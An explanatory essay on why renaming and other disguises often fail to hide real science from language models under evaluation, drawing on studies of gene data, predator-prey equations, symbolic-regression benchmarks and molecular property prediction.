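# Why renaming and obfuscation often fail to hide real science from language models

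## Why evaluators disguise real science

Companies and researchers test language models on scientific problems to find out how well the models reason. Language models learn from a very large body of text that includes textbooks, papers and databases, so a model may already hold the answer to a test question about real science. Evaluators therefore sometimes disguise a test item, changing it to try to keep a model from recognising the real science behind it. They may rename the genes or organisms, for example, or invent a world with its own rules. Disguises often fail because the science can remain recognisable without its original names.

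### Two routes to a correct answer

A model can answer a question about supplied data by reasoning from the data or by recalling what it learned in training. Both methods can produce the same answer, and a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with an answer key) then gives them the same score.

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave AI agents, which are models that can write and run code, a table of gene activity in single cells from human hamstring tendon. They asked which of four genes marks endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The correct answer is PECAM1. They also ran the question on a copy of the data with PECAM1 deleted. An agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the gene was missing but still chose it as "the only option left", and the answer earned full marks.

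Zhang and Li tested three Claude models on 18 questions from BAISBench, a benchmark that draws on published single-cell studies. Each model answered every question once with the data and once with only the question and a short background. The models answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without it, a score called the no-data baseline. When Zhang and Li also withheld the background, the baseline fell only to 78%, so most of the answers came from knowledge of the subject. Some of that 78% may not be recall, because a model can also rule out implausible options or guess on a multiple-choice test.

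Zhang and Li give a short proof that reading an agent's working on the original data cannot show whether it would change its answer to fit new evidence. For any such run, two different agents could produce the same steps and answer, yet on altered data one would change its answer to fit the evidence and the other would keep the old one. An evaluator who grades only the original run must give both agents the same score. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to change something about the test, and a disguise is one such change.

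### Known hazards and new ones

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether a model recalls an answer or reasons its way to it. A biologist who wants a standard marker for endothelial cells just needs the right name. The difference matters when evaluators have to judge whether a model could contribute to dangerous research that nobody has done yet, because recall is limited to what people have already written down, while an ability to reason carries over to new problems.

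The safety policies of two leading AI companies roughly separate help with known threats from help with novel ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and another for models that could replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "High" level for helping novices create known threats and a "Critical" level that includes enabling an expert to develop a new one. Recalling published knowledge can help a model considerably in reaching the lower thresholds, but it is not enough by itself for a novel threat, because nobody has yet written down what the model would need to recall.

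Evaluators can study a model's ability to reason about biology using harmless material. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists reasoning over biological data among the capabilities that drive useful research but that people could also misuse. A test on tendon cells therefore gives some indirect evidence of how a model would reason elsewhere in biology.

There is little direct evidence about how much language models can help with novel work. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help with known weapons but could not replace rare expert talent. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with the conclusion but objected that it relied too heavily on the opinions of a small group of experts, possibly fewer than ten. The reviewers wanted new automated tests. Such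 a test can take over part of the experts' work only if a model cannot score highly through recall, so a test writer who starts from published science has to disguise it.

### Three kinds of disguise

**Renaming** replaces names or symbols consistently and leaves every relation between them unchanged. For ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced each gene symbol with an opaque identifier such as "G21386". They applied a single random mapping to the data files, the question, the answer options, the background and any cell labels that contained a gene's name. They also deleted the columns of reference codes that a model could have used to work out the original symbols. Then they recomputed the statistic that decides each question and confirmed that the data still supported the same option. The Claude models' accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while their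 accuracy with the data fell only from 94% to 91%. This is roughly the result an evaluator hopes for, because the renaming removed most of the usable recall and left the evidence intact.

Other researchers use renaming to compare systems. In *GenoMorph* (2026), a study of models that link genetic data to disease, a text-only version of Qwen3 lost 39.66 percentage points of accuracy when identifiers replaced the names of genes and molecules. It kept 55.4% of its original score, which implies a fall from about 89% to about 49%.

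**Changed-law worlds** are invented settings in which the test writer has altered a known scientific law. For example, a physics problem might state that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, and ask what happens to the force when the distance doubles. The correct answer is that it falls to an eighth, so a model that recalls the textbook law and answers "a quarter" gets the question wrong.

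**Generated worlds** have no single real original, because a program draws their structure at random. *LUCA* (2026) introduces a harmless example, and a companion paper, *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), describes how it works. Each "organism" is a synthetic network of genes that responds to outside signals and shows observable traits. No textbook describes it, so the agent has nothing to look up. Genes have names like G001, one signal is called "burst-Y" and one trait is called "adaptation-score". An agent can suppress a gene, turn it fully on, reduce it partway or activate a signal, and then observe the result. The number of experiments it can run is the number of genes plus the number of signals plus eight. With 20 genes and three signals, that comes to 31, enough to try every gene once with little left for following up.

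The invented names seem to contribute little to this. *LUCA* compared invented names with real human gene names in 320 sessions and found no effect of the vocabulary in any paired comparison. Presumably the generated wiring is responsible, since a real gene's name gives no help when the gene's connections are made up. *LUCA* also reports that an agent's intervention in such a world can succeed even though its diagnosis is wrong, so a good result does not guarantee good reasoning.

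### *Reasoning or Reciting?*

Much of the thinking behind these tests goes back to *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). The paper cites earlier work in which researchers altered familiar problems by swapping the identifiers in computer programs or the symbols in arithmetic. Wu, Qiu and colleagues added a systematic comparison across many kinds of task, based on a simple formal idea.

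"Reasoning or Reciting?" treats a task as a function *f*<sub>w</sub> that turns an input *x* into an output *y* under a "world" *w*, the conditions under which the task is done. For addition, *w* includes the number base. People nearly always add in base 10, so it is the default world and most training examples come from it. In base 9 the digits stop at 8, so 14 + 25 makes 40 instead of 39, but the procedure of adding columns and carrying is the same. If the two versions are equally hard, a model that has learned the procedure should do about as well in base 9, while one that has mostly learned the usual sums should do worse.

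Wu and colleagues built 11 such tasks. The tasks included a fictional programming language identical to Python except that it counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, English sentences in an altered word order, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and melodies in unfamiliar keys. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. A model might fail an altered task because it had not understood the new rule, so they also asked easier control questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 answered 90% of the control questions correctly.

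GPT-4's accuracy on some of the tasks, with a prompt to think step by step, was as follows.

| Task | Usual condition | Altered condition | Usual (%) | Altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Working out a program's result | Positions count from 0 | Positions count from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Placing objects by compass direction | Standard axes | Axes turned by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 |
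| Fingering guitar chords | Standard tuning | Lowest string retuned to D | 42.5 | 25.8 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises mostly true | Premises against common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |

Without the prompt to think step by step, the gap in addition was even wider, at 100% against 23.4%. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. This seems to reflect how often each base appeared in the training text. Including sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's base-9 score to 88.4%, so it could do much of the task once it had been shown how.

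Wu and colleagues placed reasoning and recitation on a continuum, with both occurring in the same model. Scores on most altered tasks were above chance, and models that did well on the usual version tended to do well on the altered one. The scores come from models of early 2023 and are out of date. The design still matters, and so do two weaknesses that Wu and colleagues acknowledged: an altered task can overstate or understate a model's ability.

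### What a bad disguise does to a score

A disguise that a model can undo makes its reasoning look stronger than it is. Wu and colleagues saw how this could happen in their logic task, where they replaced words to make the premises false. If a model had memorised a puzzle about dogs and was given a version about headphones, it could change "headphones" back to "dogs" and give the memorised answer. The researchers found no good way to forbid this, and suspected that it helped to explain the high scores on that task. Working out which real thing a renamed thing stands for is called re-identification. It is possible in principle whenever the disguised problem is isomorphic to the original, meaning that it has the same structure under different names.

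One of the ten renamed questions in Zhang and Li's experiment, about an eye disease, gave away its answer in a different way. Models still answered it correctly 80% of the time without data, because they identified the published study from the background text and recalled which type of retinal cell it had singled out. An evaluator who saw only the final score would have thought the models had analysed the data. A disguise can also fail after publication, if the test or the key to it ends up in a model's training data.

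A disguise can also have the opposite fault and destroy information the solver needs, which makes reasoning look weaker than it is. Zhang and Li dropped one question before they began because it referred to a gene only by its function, as "the rod opsin gene". Once every gene in the data had become a number, nobody could have told which one that was. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a question about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The model answered it correctly at first, but when a placeholder replaced the word "Europe", it answered with a placeholder of its own. In another question, about the euro's rise against the dollar, a generic tag replaced the sums of money, and the model concluded that the euro had fallen. The tag removed the relation between the two amounts, which consistent renaming would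 have preserved.

An altered task can also be harder than the original. Base 11 has one more digit than base 10, and a musician who knows a tune in one key may have to recall it in that key before transposing it. Some of the drop in score then comes from the extra work. Leaks in the disguise can raise the score on the same test and partly cancel this drop, so a middling score is not evidence that the disguise worked.

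If a leak inflates the score in an assessment of hazardous capability, a company may restrict a model more than it needs to, or wrongly conclude that the model is good at new research. If the disguise removes necessary information, the company may underestimate the model and release it with weaker protections than it needs.

Even a perfectly disguised test would differ from real use, because people who use a model for their own purposes keep the real names and so get both its recall and its reasoning. On the ten gene questions, the Claude models scored 27% without data when the names were hidden and 87% when they were not. A low score on a disguised test therefore does not set an upper limit on what the model could help someone do. An evaluator who wants such a limit has to test the model with the real names as well.

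## When an invented world is the real one under new names

Suppose an evaluator sets a problem on a made-up planet where "velds" graze and "torrs" hunt them, but takes the rules from a textbook model of rabbits and foxes. A solver who knows the textbook can read "rabbit" for "veld" and "fox" for "torr" and use whatever the textbook contains. How well the disguise works depends on how much of the original's structure it keeps and how many other systems share that structure.

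### What renaming leaves in place

Here, a system is a set of things and the relations between them. Two systems are **isomorphic** if their things can be paired one to one, with none left over, so that a relation holds between two things in the first system exactly when the corresponding relation holds between their partners in the second. If the function *f* takes each thing in the first system to its partner, and relation *R* corresponds to *S*, then *R*(*p*, *q*) is true if and only if *S*(*f*(*p*), *f*(*q*)) is true. The same condition applies to relations among three or more things.

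In a hedgerow, owls eat voles and shrews, shrews eat beetles, and voles and beetles eat plants. An evaluator renames the five as K1 to K5 in random order but leaves who eats whom unchanged. Someone who knows the hedgerow can restore every name. They can identify the owls because nothing eats them, and the plants because they eat nothing. Of the two animals that owls eat, only the vole eats plants, so the other is the shrew. The remaining animal is the beetle.

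If an invented world has the same relations as a real one, a statement that refers only to those relations, such as "one member eats two others and nothing eats it", is either true of both or false of both. Renaming removes what the names conveyed, for instance that owls hunt at night, but keeps everything that follows from the relations.

Privacy researchers found the same problem in social networks, whose operators often removed users' names before sharing data but left in the connections between them. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, matched a nameless copy of the Twitter network against the photo-sharing site Flickr, using only who was connected to whom. Their algorithm re-identified a third of the users who verifiably had accounts on both sites, with an error rate of 12%.

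*An Efficient and Robust Social Network De-anonymization Attack* (2016) explains the procedure with a small example. The attacker first matches members who stand out, such as two people with unusually many connections. A third person linked to both should be among the neighbours of their counterparts in the other network, so the attacker searches only there and picks the best fit. Each match makes the next one easier. The Twitter sample had about 224,000 members and the Flickr sample 3.3 million, so the attack worked with only a rough similarity in structure between two networks that were far from isomorphic.

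### When renaming does hide the original

Renaming hides which thing is which when the structure is symmetric. If one gene switches on two others, and those two have no other connections, a solver who sees only the renamed diagram cannot tell the two apart, because swapping them leaves the diagram unchanged. The six carbon atoms in a benzene ring are interchangeable in the same way, although any chemist would still recognise the ring.

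Small networks are often symmetric. A network whose links have no direction needs at least six points before it can lack symmetry. Among all possible networks of a given size, the share with any symmetry shrinks towards zero as the size grows. Real networks are less irregular than random ones and may contain many pairs of interchangeable points, but those pairs usually sit inside a larger, distinctive structure.

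Renaming also hides the original when the structure is so simple that it fits many things. *LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the equations of 122 systems from physics, biology and other fields, which were used to test equation-discovery methods. One describes a charging capacitor and simplifies to x′ = 0.303 − 0.361x, where x′ is the rate at which x changes. Another describes a language losing speakers and simplifies to x′ = 0.32 − 0.60x. Without names or specific constants, both are x′ = A − Bx, which also describes a cup of coffee cooling. A solver given only that formula cannot tell which system it came from.

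Two published models of Alzheimer's disease on the list, one about positive feedback involving acetylcholine and the other about leaking choline, reduce to the same two equations with the same constants. Nobody could tell from the renamed equations which model they came from, but a solver might not need to, since whatever it remembers about how those equations behave applies to both.

When an invented world has a simple structure, its real origin is well hidden but the problem is easy. Test writers can make the problem harder by adding structure, but that often makes the origin identifiable.

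### The predator-prey equations in disguise

The textbook model of rabbits and foxes shows how much survives as a disguise becomes more elaborate. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed it independently in the early twentieth century:

x′ = x(a − by)

y′ = y(−c + dx)

Here x is the number of prey and y is the number of predators. Left alone, the prey grow at rate a, and each predator lowers that rate by b. Without prey, the predators die off at rate c, and each prey animal raises their growth rate by d. The populations balance when x = c/d and y = a/b. Away from that point, they rise and fall in a cycle, with predator numbers peaking after prey numbers.

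Near balance, x = c/d + p and y = a/b + q, where p and q are small. Substituting these and dropping the terms that contain pq gives p′ = −(bc/d)q and q′ = (ad/b)p. Together these give p″ = −ac·p, the equation of a weight bobbing on a spring, so a small cycle has period 2π/√(ac), which doesn't depend on b or d. *Local Stability and Lyapunov Functionals for n-Dimensional Quasipolynomial Conservative Systems* (2019) gives the same result in different letters, with the frequency as the square root of the product of the two rate constants.

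With time in years, a = 1 and c = 0.25 give √(ac) = 0.5 and a period of about 12.6 years. The table also uses b = 0.05 and d = 0.0025 and shows the model through four changes.

| Version | Equations | Balance point | Period of small cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | x′ = x(1 − 0.05y); y′ = y(−0.25 + 0.0025x) | 100 and 20 | 12.6 years |
| Renamed | V′ = V(1 − 0.05T); T′ = T(−0.25 + 0.0025V) | 100 and 20 | 12.6 years |
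| Rescaled | X′ = X(1 − Y); Y′ = 0.25Y(X − 1) | 1 and 1 | 12.6 years |
| Logarithms | u′ = 1 − 0.05e<sup>v</sup>; v′ = −0.25 + 0.0025e<sup>u</sup> | 4.6 and 3.0 | 12.6 years |
| Law changed | X′ = X(1 − Y − 0.1X); Y′ = 0.25Y(X − 1) | 1 and 0.9 | 13.3 years, dying away |

Renaming the populations V and T, for velds and torrs, hides almost nothing from anyone who has seen the equations before. Each variable still multiplies its own growth rate, and the product VT still appears with a minus sign in one equation and a plus sign in the other. The constants are also unchanged, so a solver that had memorised a worked example with those values could recognise them.

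The next version rescales each population to a multiple of its balance value, so X = dx/c and Y = by/a. This removes the constants b and d, so a reader can no longer tell from the equations that the balance was at 100 prey and 20 predators. The general form is X′ = aX(1 − Y) and Y′ = cY(X − 1). *Contribution to the study of the resonant rotation in the Solar System* (2015), a French thesis whose last example is from outside astronomy, uses this form and gives the period as 2π/√(αβ), where α and β stand for a and c.

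A solver can still recognise the products, the cycle and its period. The evaluator could also change the unit of time. The period would then be 50.3 quarter-years, which is the same length of time, and the ratio of a to c would still be 4. No choice of units can change that ratio, which is the only constant that affects the shape of the cycles.

**Taking logarithms.** Now let u = ln x and v = ln y. The rate of change of ln x is x′/x, so dividing the first equation by x and the second by y gives

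u′ = a − be<sup>v</sup>

v′ = −c + de<sup>u</sup>

These equations have exponentials in place of the products that characterize the textbook model. They are not a renaming in the strict sense, because swapping symbols would not turn one pair of formulas into the other.

Rewriting the predator-prey equations in terms of u and v, the logarithms of the two populations, still gives motion isomorphic to the original. Each possible pair of populations is a state, and taking logarithms matches it with exactly one pair of values for u and v. If one state leads to another after a given number of years, the first matching pair leads to the second after the same time. The period is still 12.6 years, and in small cycles the predators still trail the prey by a quarter of a cycle. A solver who thinks of using e<sup>u</sup> and e<sup>v</sup> as the variables gets the textbook equations back in one step.

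The new version may even be more familiar to a physicist. The quantity H = de<sup>u</sup> − cu + be<sup>v</sup> − av never changes, since its rate of change is v′u′ − u′v′, which is zero. *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) makes nearly the same substitution to put the model into Hamiltonian form, which physicists use to describe planets and pendulums by a single conserved quantity. Whether a form is "uncommon" therefore depends on what the solver has read.

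To make an invented world differ from the original model, a test writer has to change the dynamics, which is harder than it looks. Suppose the harm that predators do grows with the square of their number, so that x′ = x(a − by²). Substituting w = y² gives x′ = x(a − bw) and w′ = w(−2c + 2dx), which is the original model with c and d doubled. The period falls to 8.9 years, but a solver who spots the substitution can reuse everything else.

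The last row of the table makes a real change by adding a term −0.1X to the prey's growth rate, because the prey now crowd one another. The thesis on the solar system also covers this variant and the way its oscillations die away. With these constants, each swing is about half the size of the one before. The populations never return to an earlier state unless they start at equilibrium, whereas in the original they always do, so no renaming of states could turn one system into the other.

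Ecologists have long known about crowding, however, so this change only replaces one textbook model with another. A solver can still see that one population feeds on the other, and can expect predator numbers to lag behind prey numbers. Altered laws can be useful in a test, as a later section explains, but only if they change the answer to the question.

### How few facts identify an original

Working out which real gene or element an invented name stands for is a separate task from recognising the kind of system. Information theory gives a rough measure of how much evidence this identification takes. One bit halves a list of equally likely candidates, so picking one out of N takes log₂N bits. That is about 6.9 bits for the 118 chemical elements and about 14.3 bits for the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes.

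A fact that is true of a fraction p of the candidates supplies −log₂p bits, so a fact true of one gene in ten supplies about 3.3 bits. Suppose a problem about a renamed gene reveals five such facts, perhaps including the tissue where the gene is most active and the size of its protein. Together they supply 16.6 bits. Dividing 20,000 candidate genes by 10 five times leaves 0.2, so on average only 0.2 wrong genes would match all five facts by chance. With four facts, about two wrong genes would match.

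The sum assumes that the facts are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help the solver predict the others. Related facts supply less information than the sum. Eleven elements are gases at room temperature, so learning that "element Q" is a gas supplies about 3.4 bits. Learning that Q is one of the six noble gases that occur in nature supplies 4.3 bits. The total of 7.7 bits would be more than enough to identify Q if the facts were independent, but six candidates remain because all six are gases, so the first fact adds nothing to the second. Facts about genes overlap in the same way, since genes that work together tend to be active in the same tissues.

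A test writer can use this arithmetic to see how little information is enough to make identification possible. To succeed, a particular model must also have learned the relevant facts and be able to search by description instead of by name.

### Known equations in uncommon forms

The logarithm step changed how an equation looked while keeping its content. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) did something similar on a larger scale, in a benchmark for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a table of data. An older benchmark used 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, and language models often found them within a few attempts. The error dropped suddenly rather than gradually, which suggested that the models were recalling the formulas.

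For the part of the benchmark called LSR-Transform, Shojaee and colleagues rearranged those equations to solve for a different quantity. One original gives the energy of an oscillator:

E = ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x²

In one rewritten version the solver has to find the mass, so the formula becomes m = 4E/((ω² + ω₀²)x²). In another it has to find the frequency, so ω = √(4E/(mx²) − ω₀²). Choosing different target quantities turned the 100 equations into 471 candidates. A computer algebra program could not solve 53 of them. The researchers wanted unfamiliar problems, not just long ones, so they dropped another 307 that were much longer than the originals, which left 111.

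The best system found the correct form of 31.5% of these equations. It used GPT-4o-mini to propose formulas as short programs, while other software fitted the constants and reported the error. Each method could call its model 1,000 times per problem. The no-data baseline scored 2.1% to 7.2%. Across all methods, the rewritten equations were harder than originals of the same length.

So an unfamiliar form did make known physics harder to find, but it hid little, because the descriptions still named the variables and explained what they meant. A solver told to find an oscillator's mass from its energy, frequencies and displacement could recall the usual formula and rearrange it. The low baseline is also weaker evidence than it seems. Shojaee and colleagues write that they excluded problems that a small Llama model could solve without data, which would lower the baseline by design, although in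 their reported counts the other two filters account for every removal.

In *SR-Scientist*, Xia, Sun and Liu (2025) considered testing their system on LSR-Transform but decided against it. The system reached a small error on nearly half of the problems after the first iteration, and they suspected that it was still relying on memorisation. The result is some evidence of that, but one iteration allows up to 25 rounds of work with the data, so a capable agent might do this without memorisation.

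The other part of the benchmark, LSR-Synth, has 128 problems that combine familiar terms with invented ones. For example, a problem might take the usual equation for how a chemical reaction slows down and add a term such as sin(√A), where A is a concentration. The added term changes the law itself, so rearranging a known formula doesn't give the answer. The highest score that Shojaee and colleagues recorded in any of LSR-Synth's four fields was 28.1%, in materials science.

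If rewritten equations leave more room for recall than invented terms do, models that simply propose formulas should do better on the rewritten ones. *A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results that partly fit this prediction. It counts a problem as solved if the predictions are within 1% of the true values, after discarding the worst 5%. A Llama model solved 34% of the rewritten equations and between 0% and 24% of the problems in each of the four fields with invented terms. A Qwen model solved 24% of the rewritten equations and did worse in three of the fields, but reached 52% in materials science. Some of the invented formulas may just be easy to approximate.

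Scores on this benchmark also depend heavily on what counts as a correct answer. One method that Shojaee and colleagues ran with GPT-4o-mini came within 10% of the true values on 50% of the rewritten equations, but found the correct form of only 6%. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each formula had the right form, and it agreed with human checkers on 94.6% of a sample. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used GPT-5 instead, with instructions to prevent a common judging error, and reported that the methods it tested found the right form in single-digit percentages of cases. The two papers tested different methods, so we can't tell from their scores which judge was stricter. The 31.5% figure is for small models from before 2025 under one marking scheme.

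### Known data without the names

Abhyankar and colleagues kept the form of the equations in ODEBench and changed the names, the reverse of what LLM-SRBench did. ODEBench is a set of 63 systems that change over time, many of them from a well-known textbook by the mathematician Steven Strogatz. The researchers replaced the names of systems, variables and rates of change with generic labels such as x₀ and x₁ and removed all subject vocabulary from the prompts, but they did not change the numbers.

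The predator-prey model is number 27 in the set. Under generic labels it reads

x₀′ = x₀(1.84 − 1.45x₁)

x₁′ = −x₁(3 − 1.62x₀)

These equations are easy to recognise when written out, but the model had to find them from data and was given only a series of values for x₀ and x₁. In principle, those values still contained the balance point, the lag and the period. By the formula above, the period of a small cycle is 2π/√(1.84 × 3), or about 2.7 units of time. The paper's standard trajectories last one unit, which is less than half a cycle, so a solver would have to infer most of the loop.

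Abhyankar and colleagues tested the model Qwen3-32B on both versions. In each of 100 rounds, the model received its best equation so far and that equation's error, then proposed new equations. With the original names, it reached a near-perfect fit within a few rounds and recovered 17 of the 63 systems exactly. With generic labels, the error levelled off at around 10⁻⁴, and the model recovered only two systems.

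An error of 10⁻⁴ is still small. It is the squared error divided by the squared size of the true values, so it corresponds to a typical miss of about 1%. With the names changed, the model could find formulas that followed the curves closely, but it rarely found the law that produced them. Its success with the original names therefore seems to have depended largely on cues in the wording. Some of that help may have been legitimate, since the word "predator" suggests a type of equation even to someone who hasn't memorised any.

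The laws were still recoverable from the renamed data. Abhyankar and colleagues also built a search system, LLM-ACES, in which a language model suggests which mathematical operations to try and a separate program fits the equations. The system can collect new data from starting points where its candidate equations give different predictions. With GPT-4o-mini and the generic labels, it recovered the full form of 38 of the 63 systems. A comparable search that also chose its own data, but had no language model to recall known equations, recovered 28.

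## How models recover the original from what is left

After renaming, a model can still recognise the original from the relations between the renamed things, the numbers attached to them, the text around the problem and the files that hold the data. An evaluator who removes one of these clues may still leave the science recognisable through the others.

### Four channels that survive renaming

Renaming by definition leaves relations intact, and a solver can often work them out without a diagram. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model received only records of actions and observations from seven small simulated environments, with neutral labels on the types of observation. It recovered the structure of every environment, including that the player could see only part of the environment. The researchers judged the answers informally.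 The model could have recalled the structure rather than inferred it in every environment except one, which the researchers had partly built themselves.

Numerical values can be as distinctive as names. If objects on an invented planet fall with an acceleration of 9.81 metres per second squared, the planet is probably Earth. Models can also recognise whole tables. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers removed every example of one class from a well-known dataset, showed a model the rest and asked it to classify the missing rows. A solver that learned only from the prompt would score about zero. The model labelled the missing rows almost perfectly for two classic datasets, on iris flowers and breast cancer. It may not have relied on the values alone, since familiar column headings would also identify a table.

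The surrounding description can reveal a disguised problem if the test writer forgets to disguise it too. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt for a version of the Mystery Blocksworld puzzle in which codes such as "act3" replace action names like "stack". A comment above the codes reads "Blocks planning domain". Background text also gave away the eye-disease question in Zhang and Li's gene experiments. Another question kept the names of two mutated genes because those names also labelled the experimental groups.

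Files can contain clues that the test writer overlooks. Zhang and Li also edited some of their data, for instance by swapping two genes' values, to test whether agents would follow the change. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name that gzip compression had stored in the file's header. The data files also contained precomputed summaries that would still have shown the original evidence. Zhang and Li therefore passed every file, including the unedited originals, through a single program that dropped the summaries and reset the headers. Processing only the edited files could have created a difference in format that showed which ones they had changed. They then searched the records of all 2,944 runs for signs that an agent had looked outside its own folder, and found none.

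### Six levels of disguise for molecules

Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, closed several of these channels in stages, which they call blinding. They asked nine models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families to predict a property of a molecule, such as how well it dissolves in water, from examples of other molecules. The prompts described molecules in SMILES, a notation for writing a structure as a line of text. For example, benzene is c1ccccc1, where each c is a carbon atom and the two 1s mark where the ring closes.

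At Level 1 the prompt named the property and gave the true values. The higher levels combined three disguises: replacing the property's name with "molecular property" (or "sample property" at the top two levels), transforming the values, and changing the characters in the structure strings.

Busch and colleagues multiplied the values by −1 and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. If the boiling points in a set run from −100 °C to 300 °C, a boiling point *T* becomes 75 − *T*/4, so acetone's 56 °C becomes 61 and water's 100 °C becomes 50. This hides the familiar numbers and reverses their order but keeps their relative spacing, so the task is no harder for a solver that works from the examples alone.

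A solver can easily undo a linear change to the temperature scale if it recognises acetone and water and remembers their boiling points. These give it two points on a straight line, which are enough to work out the rule. It can then recall that ethanol boils at 78 °C and convert that to the answer, 55.5.

The researchers replaced each atom symbol and punctuation mark in the structure strings with a different character, using the same substitution throughout. Benzene might become "araaaaar". This only renames the symbols, so the branches and rings are still encoded. In principle, a solver could try to decode the strings like a newspaper cryptogram, starting from the fact that carbon is usually the most common atom in such molecules.

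### Telling a remembered number from a good estimate

To test whether a disguise stops recall, Busch and colleagues needed values that the models had certainly memorised. They used the standard atomic weights of 41 elements and 45 boiling points from Wikipedia. For values the models could not have memorised, they used antiviral potency measurements from 2025, published after the models' training data ended.

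One way to distinguish remembered numbers from estimates is to check how many digits are correct. Chloroform boils at 61.2 °C. A solver with a rough sense of how such molecules behave might answer 65 or 68, getting the first digit right, but would get the second right only by luck. A solver that remembers the number gets both right. Let *m*₁ be the share of answers with the correct first significant digit and *m*₂ the share with the first two correct. The ratio *m*₂/*m*₁, called retention, is the fraction of answers with a correct first digit that also have a correct second digit.

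With ten possible digits, retention by chance is about 10%. The exact level depends on how the true digits are distributed, and for the boiling points it is 10.5%. Full recall gives nearly 100%. So would a sufficiently precise calculation, but a language model is unlikely to calculate a boiling point to three digits from a line of text.

When the models had no examples to learn from, retention was 99.9% for atomic weights, 81.7% for boiling points and 9.3% for the antiviral measurements. The statistic therefore separated the known cases as it should.

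Busch and colleagues then applied the disguises to the memorised values and gave the models about 30 examples each time. The table shows retention pooled over the nine models.

| Level | Name of the property | Values | Structure strings | Boiling points (%) | Atomic weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Given | Original | Original | 87 | 100 |
| 2 | Given or closely hinted at | Transformed | Original | 52 | 77 |
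| 3 | Hidden | Original | Original | 83 | 100 |
| 4 | Hidden | Transformed | Original | 27 | 31 |
| 5 | Hidden | Original | Substituted | 18 | Not tested |
| 6 | Hidden | Transformed | Substituted | 13 | Not tested |

A list of recognisable compounds beside their true boiling points shows what the property is, even without its name. When the name was hidden, eight of the nine models still recalled values well above chance. The exception was GPT-5 nano, one of the smallest models, whose retention fell from 66% to 11%.

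Transforming the values worked against some models but not others. When the property was named, retention fell to zero for GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 nano but stayed at 74% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 79% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two Gemini models must have recalled the true values and worked out the conversion. Retention was only 31% for GPT-5, also a large model, so a model's general strength doesn't fully predict whether it can undo this disguise.

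Using both disguises suppressed much of the recall. Five of the nine models became statistically indistinguishable from chance on the boiling points, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still reached 56%. These figures may understate what the models remembered, because an answer on the transformed scale counts only if the model also converts the value correctly. A model that recalled 78 °C but slightly misjudged the scale could appear to have recalled nothing.

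When Busch and colleagues also disguised the structure strings, retention fell to 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 20% that includes chance, and no single model was clearly above chance. Even with the true values left in place, only Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above chance, at 27%. The most important factor was whether the model could identify the molecule. Because they had only 45 compounds, the researchers could not rule out a small remaining leak.

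The top two levels of disguise could not be tested on atomic weights. Each element appears only once in the set, so once its symbol is changed, the examples contain nothing from which a model could work out its weight.

### The benchmarks with no exact recall to hide

The study focused mainly on three benchmarks that chemists have used for years. They cover solubility, lipophilicity (how readily a compound dissolves in fat compared with water) and the energy needed to break a molecule into atoms. All three date from before 2018 and are freely available, so models seemed likely to have memorised answers from them.

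The models showed no sign of reciting the values. Without examples, retention was 10.8% for solubility, 11.6% for lipophilicity and 17.8% for the energies. The figure for the energies is higher because their second digits bunch together, and retention at the third digit was only 7.6%. The models still predicted solubility well, with a median correlation of 0.78 between predicted and measured values. They seem to have learned roughly how solubility depends on structure without memorizing the table.

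Busch and colleagues suggest that how people publish numbers may matter more than how old the numbers are. Boiling points appear as plain text on many web pages, while benchmark values circulate as separate data files. The researchers caution that their test detects only exact recall. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) supports this caution. In every reported trial, exact recall of hidden entries in a widely used dataset called "adult" was 0 out of 250, yet the study concluded that exact recall is a coarse and unreliable sign of whether a model has learned from a table.

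The models had little or no exact recall of the data, so the disguises mainly kept them from using general knowledge of chemistry. With 1,000 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation on lipophilicity fell from 0.72 at Level 1 to 0.35 at Level 6, while on solubility it fell only from 0.96 to 0.93. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation on the energies rose from 0.06 to 0.44, apparently because the disguise stopped it from applying mistaken expectations.

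When the strings were fully disguised, no model clearly beat a simple statistical method based on character counts. The models could have learned little more than that longer strings, or strings with more of a certain symbol, tend to have higher values.

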